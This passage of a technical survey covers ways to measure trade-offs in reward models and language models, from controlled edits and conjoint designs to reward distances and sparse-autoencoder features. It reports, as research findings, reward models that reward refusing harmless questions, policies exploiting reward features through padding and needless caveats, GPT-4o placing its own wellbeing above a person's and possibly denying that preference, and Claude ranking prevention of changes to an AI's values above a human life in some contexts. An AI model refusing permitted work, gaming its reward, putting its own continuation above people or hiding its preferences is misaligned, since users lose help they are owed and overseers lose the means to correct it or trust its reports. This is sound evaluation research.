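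In their example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has one adjustable parameter, $\theta$. The policy gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making the response worth 1 more likely always makes the best response less likely. Suppose the policy starts with equal probabilities and nearly all the training pairs compare the responses worth 1 and 0. With $\lambda = 1$, DPO fits those pairs by setting $\theta$ to about 1, which gives the three responses probabilities of 67%, 9% and 24%. The best response is now the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 1 to 0.85. If we instead optimize the same policy on the true reward with the same penalty, the best response gets a probability of about 66%.

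The preference labels in this example are correct and unlimited in number, so the failure comes entirely from the policy's representation and the mix of pairs. A large language model has far more freedom than a policy with one adjustable number, and the example doesn't show how often such reversals happen in practice. As a remedy, Gopalan and colleagues add extra variables to the loss, so that the reward can fit the pairs without forcing the policy in the wrong direction. In their experiments with language models, this method matched people's preferences on new pairs better than ordinary DPO did.

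*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that DPO has the advantage over training with a separate reward model when the policy can represent the best behaviour but the reward model can't represent the true reward. But a reward model only has to score complete responses, whereas a DPO policy has to learn how each successive token affects the final reward. This helps explain why developers can sometimes get acceptable results from a reward model much smaller than the policy it trains.

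## Measuring trade-offs from scores and choices

Policies trained on two slightly different reward models can behave in opposite ways, so developers need to know a reward model's trade-offs before they train a policy on it. The usual test, accuracy on held-out preference pairs, doesn't measure these trade-offs. Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of these pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher, with ties counting as half.

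Suppose accuracy and brevity favour the same response in 96% of test pairs and conflict in the other 4%. In every conflict, one reward model scores the more accurate response higher, and another scores the briefer response higher. The two models agree on the other 96% of pairs. If annotators usually prefer the more accurate response in a conflict, but only 75% of all labels match the annotators' usual preference, the first model scores 75% and the second 73%. On a test of 1,000 pairs, each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the gap looks like noise. On the 40 conflicting pairs alone, the scores would be about 75% and 25%, but calculating them requires knowing which pairs conflict.

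Experiments have also found that a reward model's accuracy on preference pairs can fail to predict how useful it is for training policies. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), reward models with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on preference pairs, but the larger one was notably better for training policies. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites several studies in which high accuracy on familiar data did not guarantee good results from training.

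*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes two harmlessness reward models. The first rewarded a policy for refusing to answer innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, and the second penalized it. Policies trained on the first model, with most of the weight on harmlessness, refused such questions. The problem didn't arise on a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing was right, so testing only on harmful prompts would have missed it.

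### Controlled edits

A more direct test is to change one attribute of a response, keep everything else the same and record the change in reward. Exhaustive token search can show which one-word answer scores higher, but controlled edits can show how much of one attribute makes up for another. For example, researchers could add a correct fact to a set of answers, separately add 100 words with no new information to the same answers, and compare the changes in reward.

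| | One more correct fact | 100 more words | Words worth one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.6 | +0.2 | 300 |
| Model B | +0.5 | +0.05 | 1,000 |

The two models reward facts almost equally, so that column alone does not show how differently they trade facts against length. A policy trained on model A can make up for leaving out a fact with 300 words of padding, while one trained on model B needs 1,000.

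The ratios are easier to compare than the raw scores because the scale of the scores depends partly on things that don't affect the model's trade-offs, such as how consistently annotators chose and how long training lasted. If we doubled all of model A's scores, a fact would add 1.2 and 100 words would add 0.4, but a fact would still be worth 300 words.

The scale can also vary from prompt to prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so nothing guarantees a common scale across prompts. Suppose that on one prompt, adding a fact raises the score by 0.6 and adding 100 words raises it by 0.2, while on another the increases are 5 and 0.5. A fact is then worth 300 words on the first prompt and 1,000 on the second. Averaging the effects before dividing gives 800 words, because the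 prompt with the larger score changes dominates. It is safer to make both edits to the same response, calculate a rate for each prompt and report how the rates vary.

Ratios are unstable when the denominator is close to zero. If model B's 0.05 has a standard error of 0.03, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of 100 words runs from about −0.01 to 0.11. A fact could then be worth 460 words or any larger number, and if the effect of words is negative, no number of added words would match a fact. Inverting the ratio gives a finite range, with 100 words worth 0.1 facts and an interval from about −0.02 to 0.22. Researchers should also report the two effects separately, since a large rate can mean either that facts raise the score a lot or that words barely raise it.

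### Correcting imperfect edits

It would be simpler to take an existing dataset and compare the average reward of long and short responses. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call this the naive method, because it credits length with the effect of anything that tends to accompany it. What we want is the average treatment effect,

$$\text{ATE} = E\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big],$$

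where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same response to prompt $X$, identical except that only the first has the attribute.

A language model can write the missing version, but it tends to change other things too. In one of the paper's examples, a film review full of typos begins with a vowel and gets a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. To avoid counting the effect of such extra changes, Reber and colleagues have the language model rewrite its first rewrite to restore the original attribute, then compare the two rewrites. In this example, the second rewrite began with a vowel, had no typos and also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect is zero.

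They tested this by taking reviews that began with a vowel and adding typos to a growing share of their words. As the typos increased, the naive method and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates of the effect of starting with a vowel, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting about 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

The correction provably works on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward adds to that of the attribute. Both assumptions are doubtful for length. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may add facts, while one asked to shorten it may cut only padding. If adding 100 words also added half a fact, model A's reward would rise by 0.5 instead of 0.2, and a fact would appear to be worth only 120 words. Researchers can check for this by counting the facts in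 each edited version.

The double rewrite also treats attributes as present or absent, so measuring a trade-off rate in words requires recording how many words each edit added. Adding an attribute to responses that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from responses that have it, so a rate measured by padding short answers may not hold for trimming long ones.

On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported bias towards long answers may come from naive measurement. One of the models had been designed to correct several biases in another, including length bias. The improvement on length was smaller when measured with the double rewrite than with the naive method, and the double rewrite results also indicated that the correction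 might have introduced a penalty for complexity.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewrites to measure five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. It also collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per attribute. Four reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. But people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with the majority of judges on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with over 50% of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. We therefore need to know what people prefer before we can treat a model's strong preference for an attribute as evidence of bias.

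These percentages measure how often an attribute raises the reward, but not by how much. A model that adds 0.01 for jargon gets the same percentage as one that adds 1, even though a much smaller gain in accuracy would outweigh the jargon in the first model. All four reward models were trained on the same preference collection but started from different Gemma and Llama base models, so comparing them could have tested the effect of representation, but Bharadwaj and colleagues averaged their main results over the four.

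### Factorial designs

Editing one attribute at a time can't show whether its effect depends on the others. Conjoint experiments, which are common in political science, vary several attributes at once. A participant chooses between two profiles, such as imaginary election candidates, whose attributes are randomly assigned. Researchers could test a reward model similarly by having it score 16 versions of each answer, covering every combination of accurate or inaccurate, warm or cold, long or short, and list or prose.

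Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, describe the usual summary, the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the average effect of changing one attribute from one level to another, taken over the combinations of all the other attributes. It equals the difference between two marginal means,

$$\text{AMCE}(a_1, a_0) = \mu(a_1) - \mu(a_0),$$

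where $\mu(a_1)$ is the average outcome for profiles with level $a_1$.

The average marginal component effect (AMCE) depends on the mix of feature combinations in the design. Suppose warmth adds 0.4 to the reward of an accurate answer and 0.1 to that of an inaccurate one. If half the answers are accurate, the AMCE of warmth is 0.25. If 90% are accurate, it is 0.37, even with the same reward model. Conditional AMCEs, calculated separately for accurate and inaccurate answers, are 0.4 and 0.1 in both cases. To estimate a trade-off rate, researchers should use the mix of responses that a policy is likely to write, or report the conditional effects.

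The measured trade-off also depends on whether the outcome is a score or a choice. Suppose a reward model always picks the higher-scoring of two random profiles, each either accurate or not and either warm or not. If accuracy has more weight than warmth, the model ranks the four possible profiles in the same order whether accuracy counts 1.1 times as much or 100 times as much. Accuracy raises the chance of winning by 50 percentage points and warmth raises it by 25, so the ratio of the two AMCEs is always 2. Using the scores avoids this problem. When only choices are available, attributes with many levels help, because the level at which the choice switches shows the trade-off. If one answer has an extra fact and the other has extra words, model A's choice switches at 300 extra words and model B's at 1,000.

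Another common summary of a conjoint experiment is a set of part-worth utilities. Waggoner (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, writes the utility of an option $x$ as

$$U(x) = \alpha + \sum_k \sum_\ell \beta_{k\ell}\, d_{k\ell}(x),$$

where $d_{k\ell}$ is 1 if attribute $k$ is at level $\ell$ and 0 otherwise. Only differences between levels of the same attribute are meaningful, because we could add a constant to every level of warmth and subtract it from $\alpha$ without changing any total. The trade-off rate is the ratio of two such differences. This model has no interactions, so it can't represent warmth that is worth more in an accurate answer unless we add a term for the combination.

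To check whether a reward model's rates match those of people, a developer also needs data on human choices. Language models are not yet a good substitute for human participants. Hung and colleagues repeated six published conjoint studies with five language models in place of the participants. The models often matched how frequently people chose each attribute and sometimes matched the direction of its effect, but did poorly on the size of effects. The published results may have been in the models' training data, which should have helped them.

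### Exchange rates from choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated trade-offs from the choices of language models, which don't output a reward. They gave a model two outcomes and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome. The fit assumes that the utility of outcome $o$ varies from one choice to the next, with a normal distribution of mean $\mu_o$ and variance $\sigma_o^2$. The model then prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\Phi(z)$, where

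$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

and $\Phi(z)$ means the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

To get exchange rates, they asked about different quantities of each good and fitted a curve,

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

Setting the utilities of two goods equal shows that $N_X$ units of X are worth

$$N_Y = \exp\!\left(\frac{a_X \ln N_X + b_X - b_Y}{a_Y}\right)$$

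units of Y. If both slopes are 1 and $b_X$ is 2.3 higher than $b_Y$, a unit of X is worth ten units of Y at any quantity. With different slopes, the rate depends on the quantity. If $b_X = b_Y$ and the slopes are 1 for X and 0.8 for Y, 10 units of X are worth 18 of Y, but 1,000 units of X are worth about 5,600 of Y.

By this method, GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. They also put GPT-4o's own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when someone asks directly.

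The logarithmic curve often fitted the utilities very well, but the exponential in the conversion magnifies small errors. If $b_X$ is wrong by 0.5, the rate is wrong by a factor of 1.6 when $a_Y$ is 1 and by 12 when $a_Y$ is 0.2. As before, a denominator near zero inflates the error, but here the exponential makes the effect worse. The direction of a large difference is therefore more reliable than its exact size.

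### Rates that change with context

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rates are stable. They asked five language models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no writing task. The 50 outcomes covered human lives, money, animals, world events and the interests of AI systems. In each context, they asked about every pair 20 times, 10 times in each order.

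The broad ranking of outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Trhlik and colleagues also calculated the ratio of utilities for every pair of outcomes in each context. Across contexts, a pair's largest ratio was a median of 2.47 times its smallest, and for 5% of pairs it was over 38 times. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other contexts.

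Some of the 2.47-fold gap must be noise, because the largest of five estimates would exceed the smallest even if context had no effect. If each ratio had a random error of 20%, the typical gap would be a factor of about 1.6. The errors are probably smaller than that for most outcomes, since 980 choices inform each utility in each context. In a related experiment on ranking countries, context changed significantly more of Llama 3.3 70B's results (37%) than paraphrasing (10%) or sampling temperature (5%).

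The very large shifts are less convincing. The researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero, so an outcome that barely matters, such as receiving $1, may have a utility near zero, and dividing by it produces huge ratios. When they always divided by the utility of receiving $1 million, the ratios shifted by a factor of 1.92 on average. These ratios also differ from Mazeika and colleagues' rates, which are the number of units of one good worth one unit of another. If the ratio of a life's utility to that of $1 million doubles, the amount of money worth one life doubles only if utility rises in proportion to money.

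The experiment tested language models' choices rather than reward models' scores, but a reward model also reads the prompt, so its trade-off rates can vary with the prompt too. Researchers who report that a fact is worth 300 words should therefore say which kinds of prompts they used to measure it.

### Separating preferences from errors in choosing

A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time. Annotators, policies and language-model judges are less consistent, and their mistakes can distort a measured trade-off rate. Suppose a judge's preferences correspond to log-odds of 5 for an extra correct fact and 1 for a warm tone, a ratio of 5. If the judge picks at random in 10% of comparisons, it chooses the extra fact 94.4% of the time and the warm tone 70.8% of the time. These percentages convert back to log-odds of 2.8 and 0.9, a ratio of 3.2. Random choices reduce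 the stronger measured preference more because they make near-unanimous choices impossible.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) fits preferences and errors together. In its model, the chance of choosing an action rises with $e^{\beta q}$, where $q$ is the action's value and $\beta$ is the precision of the choice. A separate lapse rate covers random choices. Other parameters allow for repeating the previous action, undervaluing future results and planning only one step ahead.

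Choices alone can't separate the size of the weights from the precision $\beta$, because doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ gives the same choice probabilities. The researchers therefore fix the total size of the weights and interpret only their relative sizes. Murthy and colleagues' model of polite speech has a similar precision parameter.

One study tested three language models in three games, in which players balance their own earnings against a partner's earnings, inequality and harm to the environment. It also gave the models 15 choice tasks meant to measure the same preferences, including ten established tests and five designed for the study. All three language models weighted their own earnings and the partner's about equally in the choice tasks, but gave almost no weight to the partner's earnings in the games. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games. A model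 fitted to choices in one game still helped predict choices in the others, so the difference between the games and the choice tasks is unlikely to be only noise.

To check the method, Abels and colleagues instructed the language models to follow particular priorities. The estimated weights correlated strongly with the intended ones, at 0.83 for the choice tasks and between 0.87 and 0.92 for the games. But under instructions to care only about the environment, the estimated weight was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another. The language model may have followed the instructions less closely in the second game, or the method may have estimated its priorities incorrectly. The safest course is to measure trade-offs in the kind of task where they will matter.

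### Distances between whole reward functions

Controlled edits test only the attributes researchers think of. Reward distances instead use a single number to compare two reward functions over a whole set of situations. They come from reinforcement learning, where an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ and reaches state $s'$, earning the reward $R(s,a,s')$.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first removes potential shaping, which means adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for some function $\Phi$ of the state, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. Shaping pays an agent for reaching some states and charges it for leaving them, and never changes which policy is best. EPIC then measures the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen set of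 transitions, called the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

If a language model's whole response counts as one action, after which the episode ends, shaping can only add the same constant to the score of every response to a given prompt. That constant is the zero point, which preference pairs don't determine. EPIC then amounts to subtracting each prompt's average score and correlating what remains.

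EPIC averages over transitions that may be impossible in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward can be very inaccurate on such transitions because its training data included nothing similar. A language reward model would have the same problem if its average score for answers to a tax question included scores for recipes. The paper's alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses information about which states can follow which. Gleave and colleagues deliberately included impossible transitions in EPIC because some may become possible when the environment changes.

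*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that also ignore how an action's reward is divided among its possible results. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 count the same as rewards of 0 and 2. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only in this way, by shaping or by a positive scale factor. The STARC distance between the true reward and another reward function gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, the most true reward an agent can lose by optimizing the other function. Gleave and colleagues had proved only an upper bound for EPIC and argued that no distance could give a lower bound in every environment. STARC distances can give one because they are calculated for a particular environment.

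*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) interprets a STARC distance near 0 between two rewards as meaning that they rank policies almost identically, near 1 as meaning that they rank them almost oppositely, and near 0.5 as meaning that they are unrelated. The value for unrelated rewards should probably be higher than 0.5. STARC distance is half the distance between the two rewards after each is scaled to length 1, which is 0.71 when they are perpendicular. EPIC gives the same value.

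All three distances ignore the scale of the rewards. Scale can matter in RLHF because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the KL penalty. Doubling would raise the earlier odds of 148 to 1 to about 22,000 to 1, even though the distance between the original and doubled rewards is zero.

Two reward models can also be a small distance apart and still make opposite trade-offs. Suppose 1% of the responses in the coverage distribution are refusals of harmless questions. One reward model gives every refusal +1 and the other gives every refusal −1. Both give +1 to the same half of the remaining responses and −1 to the other half. Their correlation is 0.98 and their distance is only 0.10. But a policy trained on the first model could earn the highest possible reward by refusing every harmless question, while a policy trained on the second would avoid refusing.

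EPIC's regret bound accounts for this, but becomes too large to be useful. The bound is proportional to a factor $K$, which is at least the ratio of how often a policy visits a transition to how often that transition occurs in the coverage distribution. For a policy that always refuses, $K$ is at least 100, so with a distance of 0.10, the bound is at least 160 times the overall size of the reward function. Separate distances for refusals, long answers, medical questions and so on would be more informative, though someone still has to choose the categories.

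Distances are more useful for choosing which reward models to examine more closely. Gleave and colleagues suggest using them to group reward models trained with different methods or data. Researchers could then take two models from different groups, find the responses whose scores differ most between them, and design controlled edits to find out why.

### A test of representation-dependence

None of the experiments described so far holds everything constant except the representation and then measures trade-off rates. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) comes close from the other direction. It trained a linear head on fixed features from Llama 3.1 8B, using 10,000 pairs from each of four preference datasets, so the representation stayed the same while the data changed. A test of representation-dependence would do the reverse:

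1. Choose several representations, such as the layers of a single base model, or one layer with and without a stretched feature. Different base models are more realistic but harder to compare cleanly.
2. Train a reward model on each representation with the same preference pairs, loss, optimizer and penalty. Repeat this with at least five random seeds, and use the same five resampled versions of the dataset for every representation.
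3. Check that the models fit the training pairs about equally well. If one fits much worse, its representation may lack an attribute altogether.
4. Score the same edited responses with every model, and calculate the trade-off rate for each kind of prompt.
5. Compare the variation between representations with the variation between seeds.
6. Train policies on reward models with clearly different rates, and measure the same attributes in what the policies write.

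The comparison with seeds is essential. On a logarithmic scale, which treats doubling and halving alike, rates of 300 and 1,000 words differ by 1.2. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.2, that difference is far too large to be chance. If it is 1.0, two runs with the same representation would differ by at least that much about 40% of the time. (When a rate can be negative, logarithms don't work, and it is better to compare how many facts 100 words are worth.)

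With several seeds per representation, we can estimate how much of the variation in trade-off rates comes from the representation. Suppose there are five seeds for each representation, and the variance between seeds with the same representation is 0.25. The average for each representation has a noise variance of 0.25/5, or 0.05. If the variance of these averages is 0.30, the representation accounts for 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The total variance of a single run is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, so half of it comes from the representation. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment with copies of T5 had the right structure for this calculation, but did not measure trade-off rates.

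Two controls would show whether the test is working. Rotating the features should not change the rates if the model is trained by plain gradient descent from zero weights. Stretching one feature should change them, but the effect should shrink as researchers add pairs that separate the attributes. If it doesn't shrink, the cause is probably something other than too little data to determine the weights.

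Researchers should start all the policies from the same model and put the rewards on a common scale, so that the KL penalty is equally strong for each. They should also do several training runs per reward model, because reinforcement learning adds its own randomness. Best-of-$n$ selection takes less compute and can serve as a first check.

A difference in the policies would be strong evidence that the representation matters in practice, but similar policies would not prove that it doesn't. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers X to Y to Z and a learned reward that ranks them X, Z, Y. An agent trained on that reward goes to X, as the user wants, but if X becomes unavailable, it goes to Z instead of Y. Similarly, if adding words is easy and finding facts is hard, policies trained on models A and B might both write long answers. A strict word limit would force both policies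 to choose between facts and padding, which could reveal the difference.

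## Measuring trade-offs from a reward model's internal features

A reward model's internal activity may reveal attributes that nobody thought to test with controlled edits. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, rewrites this activity as a small number of active features. People can often tell what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most. If the reward head is linear, the autoencoder splits a score into a sum with one contribution per feature.

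### Splitting a score into contributions

Let $h$ be the list of numbers that the reward head reads, so that $r = w \cdot h + b$. The autoencoder's encoder turns $h$ into activations $z_i$, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds $h$ approximately by adding up a direction $d_i$ for each active feature, plus a fixed offset. Substituting this sum into the reward gives

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i + \text{offset}, \qquad r \approx \sum_i z_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + c,$$

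where $c$ is the same for every response. The coefficient $w \cdot d_i$ is what one unit of feature $i$'s activation adds to the score.

Suppose $h$ has three coordinates and $w = (0.6, 0.5, 0)$. The autoencoder has features for specific facts, sympathy and vague advice, with directions $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,-0.8,0.6)$. Their coefficients are 0.6, 0.5 and −0.4. The table applies these coefficients to a curt answer and a warm one.

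| Feature | Coefficient | Activation, curt answer | Activation, warm answer | Effect on curt answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific facts | 0.6 | 4 | 2 | +1.2 |
| Sympathy | 0.5 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Vague advice | −0.4 | 0 | 1 | +0.4 |
| Total, without the constant | | 2.4 | 2.3 | +0.1 |

The features for facts and vague advice are both decisive, since the warm answer would win without either one.

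The coefficients alone don't give a trade-off rate between attributes. A unit of activation on the facts feature is worth 1.2 units on the sympathy feature, but a unit of activation doesn't correspond to one fact or one kind sentence. Finding the rate requires editing a response and measuring how the features change. If adding one correct fact raises the facts feature by 2 units and lowers the vague-advice feature by 0.5, the fact is worth 1.4 points of reward.

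The sum also leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If that part adds 0.3 to the warm answer and nothing to the curt one, the warm answer actually wins by 0.2. Errors of this size are realistic. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that passing reward models' activity through autoencoders, without changing any feature, moved the scores by between 0.65 and 1.14 points in the first ten layers, and that the errors grew sharply in later layers. It used existing autoencoders trained on the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, so autoencoders trained on the reward model itself should do better.

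The formula applies directly only to the layer that feeds into the head, because the rest of the network transforms features from earlier layers before they reach the head. *reward-lens* applied the head to each layer of a Skywork reward model in turn. On average, the score difference between two responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. The coefficients of middle-layer features could therefore be a poor guide to that model's scores.

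### SARM and SparseRM

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the reconstruction error by computing the reward directly from the sparse features. Their model, SARM, passes the output of the lower half of a Llama 3 model through the frozen encoder of a sparse autoencoder and then a linear head, so the score is exactly $\sum_i z_i w_i$. The version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama has 65,536 features, with at most 192 active at once. The researchers trained the autoencoder on the last token of each sentence in ordinary web text, hoping to capture the meaning of whole sentences. They then trained the head and the layers below the encoder on preference pairs.

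GPT-4o described each feature based on texts that activated it. The features it labeled as calculation and programming and as ethical considerations had positive weights (0.00080 and 0.00071, respectively). Those for offensive language and harmful advice had negative weights (−0.00083 and −0.00088). These descriptions are less precise than they sound. For example, the texts that activated the "ethical considerations" feature include a routine invitation to ask more questions.

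Changing the weight of one safety feature raised scores for good answers to safety prompts and barely changed scores for other responses. This shows the feature is seldom active on those, since a weight only affects responses on which its feature is active. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional Skywork reward model built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so using sparse features doesn't have to make a reward model less accurate. With a random encoder in place of its trained one, SARM scored 68.4.

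*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects 128 features that are active more often on preferred responses than on rejected ones, and 128 with the opposite pattern, instead of using the whole dictionary. It measures how far a response's representation points along each feature's direction and feeds the results to a small neural network. Trained on 1,000 labelled examples with a frozen Gemma 2 9B model, SparseRM had the highest accuracy of the reward models compared on TruthfulQA and beat most of them on two safety datasets, while training less than 1% as many parameters. But because the small network is nonlinear, the score is not a sum of feature contributions, and the trade-off between two features can vary from response to response.

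### The IR³ scorecard

Sometimes researchers can sample from a policy but have no access to the reward model that trained it. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a reward from the policy's behaviour by training a new reward network to score one response from the trained policy above four from the starting model. This works because, at the optimum of KL-penalized training, the reward determines how much more likely each response has become.

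They then train an autoencoder on the network's last layer, with a loss that penalizes errors in the score as well as errors in $h$:

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,(w\cdot h - w\cdot\hat h)^2.$$

The second term matters because an autoencoder can reconstruct most of $h$ well and still lose the small part that the reward head uses. The resulting "scorecard" lists each active feature's contribution to the score.

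To find features that a policy exploits, the researchers collected bad responses that scored highly and looked for features that contributed at least two standard deviations more than usual to the score. For a policy that wrote overlong answers, they found 22 such features: eight for verbose elaboration, six for repetition, five for needless caveats and three for padding with lists. The combined contribution of the flagged features identified bad responses with an AUC of between 0.86 and 0.91 in three settings, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the original reward. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad response above a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. Penalizing the flagged features during further training also cut one policy's refusals of harmless prompts from 23.4% to 8.2%.

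This method needs a few hundred examples of the bad behaviour, so it helps less with problems nobody has noticed. The scorecard also describes the reconstructed reward rather than the original, and the rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 across five reward models. Two rewards can make opposite trade-offs even when their correlation is 0.98, as in the earlier example of two rewards that disagreed about refusals.

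### Measurable and expressed preferences

Autoencoders can also analyse preference data before anyone trains a reward model on it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use a much smaller dictionary, with 32 features, about four of them active for each pair of responses. Their method has three steps:

1. They convert each response into a text embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes its content, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. They train the autoencoder on these differences.
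2. A language model reads five pairs that strongly activate a feature and describes how the responses differ. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its activations.
3. For each remaining feature, they fit a logistic regression, $P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$, where $z_j$ is the feature's activation and $\ell$ is the difference in word count.

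The first two steps identify a dataset's measurable preferences, the ways its paired responses differ, without using the annotators' choices. The third step estimates expressed preferences, the differences that predict which response annotators choose. If the two responses in every pair take the same moral position, the data can't show which position annotators prefer.

The way developers generate responses affects which trade-offs a reward model can learn from the data. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from one model told to express diverse values, and they differed more in content.

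Movva and colleagues analysed these two datasets along with HH-RLHF, LMArena, Reddit, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The sparse features predicted annotators' choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned from Llama 3.2 3B. On average, the features recovered 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of that of the full embeddings, so most of the lost signal was missing from the embeddings.

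Preferences about refusals differed sharply between the datasets. In LMArena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points at equal length. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered that chance by 14 points. A reward model trained on both datasets would have to average these preferences or learn to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

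To test whether the refusal feature mattered for training, the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs that activated it most. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained on the reversed labels scored 46.2%, and its other scores were about the same. This is strong evidence that the original labels on these pairs led the reward model to favour unsafe answers. That conclusion doesn't depend on the feature's description being exactly right, because the experiment changed the labels of whole responses.

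### Feature imprints in SEAL

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, start with named attributes and estimate their effects on a reward model's scores. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses in HH-RLHF for 19 attributes, such as harmlessness and eloquence. The researchers then fitted

$$r = \alpha_{\text{prompt}} + \sum_k \beta_k t_k + \text{error},$$

where $t_k$ is 1 if the response has attribute $k$ and 0 otherwise. They call $\beta_k$ the attribute's "feature imprint". The separate constant for each prompt removes differences in score between prompts.

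The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in an OpenAssistant reward model trained without HH-RLHF and 2.09 in a later one whose training included it. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. In the later model, being harmless was worth about 2.6 times as much as being eloquent. Because all the attributes enter one regression, this ratio is closer to a trade-off rate than a ratio of two coefficients from Movva and colleagues' separate regressions would be.

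The later model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. Some of the annotators' labels for those pairs may be wrong or arbitrary. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators on only 34% of the pairs that both reward models ranked against them, compared with 86% of the pairs that both models ranked as the annotators did. Revel and colleagues also warn that different language models sometimes label the same attribute differently, which would change the imprints.

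### Principal components

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, look for several trade-offs in one preference dataset. They subtract each rejected response's features from the preferred response's and find the principal components of the differences, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the differences vary along them. Each direction serves as a reward head. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents this as a way to break complex preferences into interpretable parts.

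Some heads matched particular preferences. On a frozen Gemma 2B reward model, one head ranked 96.4% of humour pairs correctly, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary head trained on the same data. The researchers reported the best of 100 heads for each attribute. With about 80 test pairs, the best of 100 random guessers would score around 64%, so luck can't explain the humour result.

The theory behind the method is weaker. Luo and colleagues argue that when score differences are small, the best Bradley–Terry weights approximately satisfy

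$$\Sigma w = \frac{2\lambda}{c}\,w,$$

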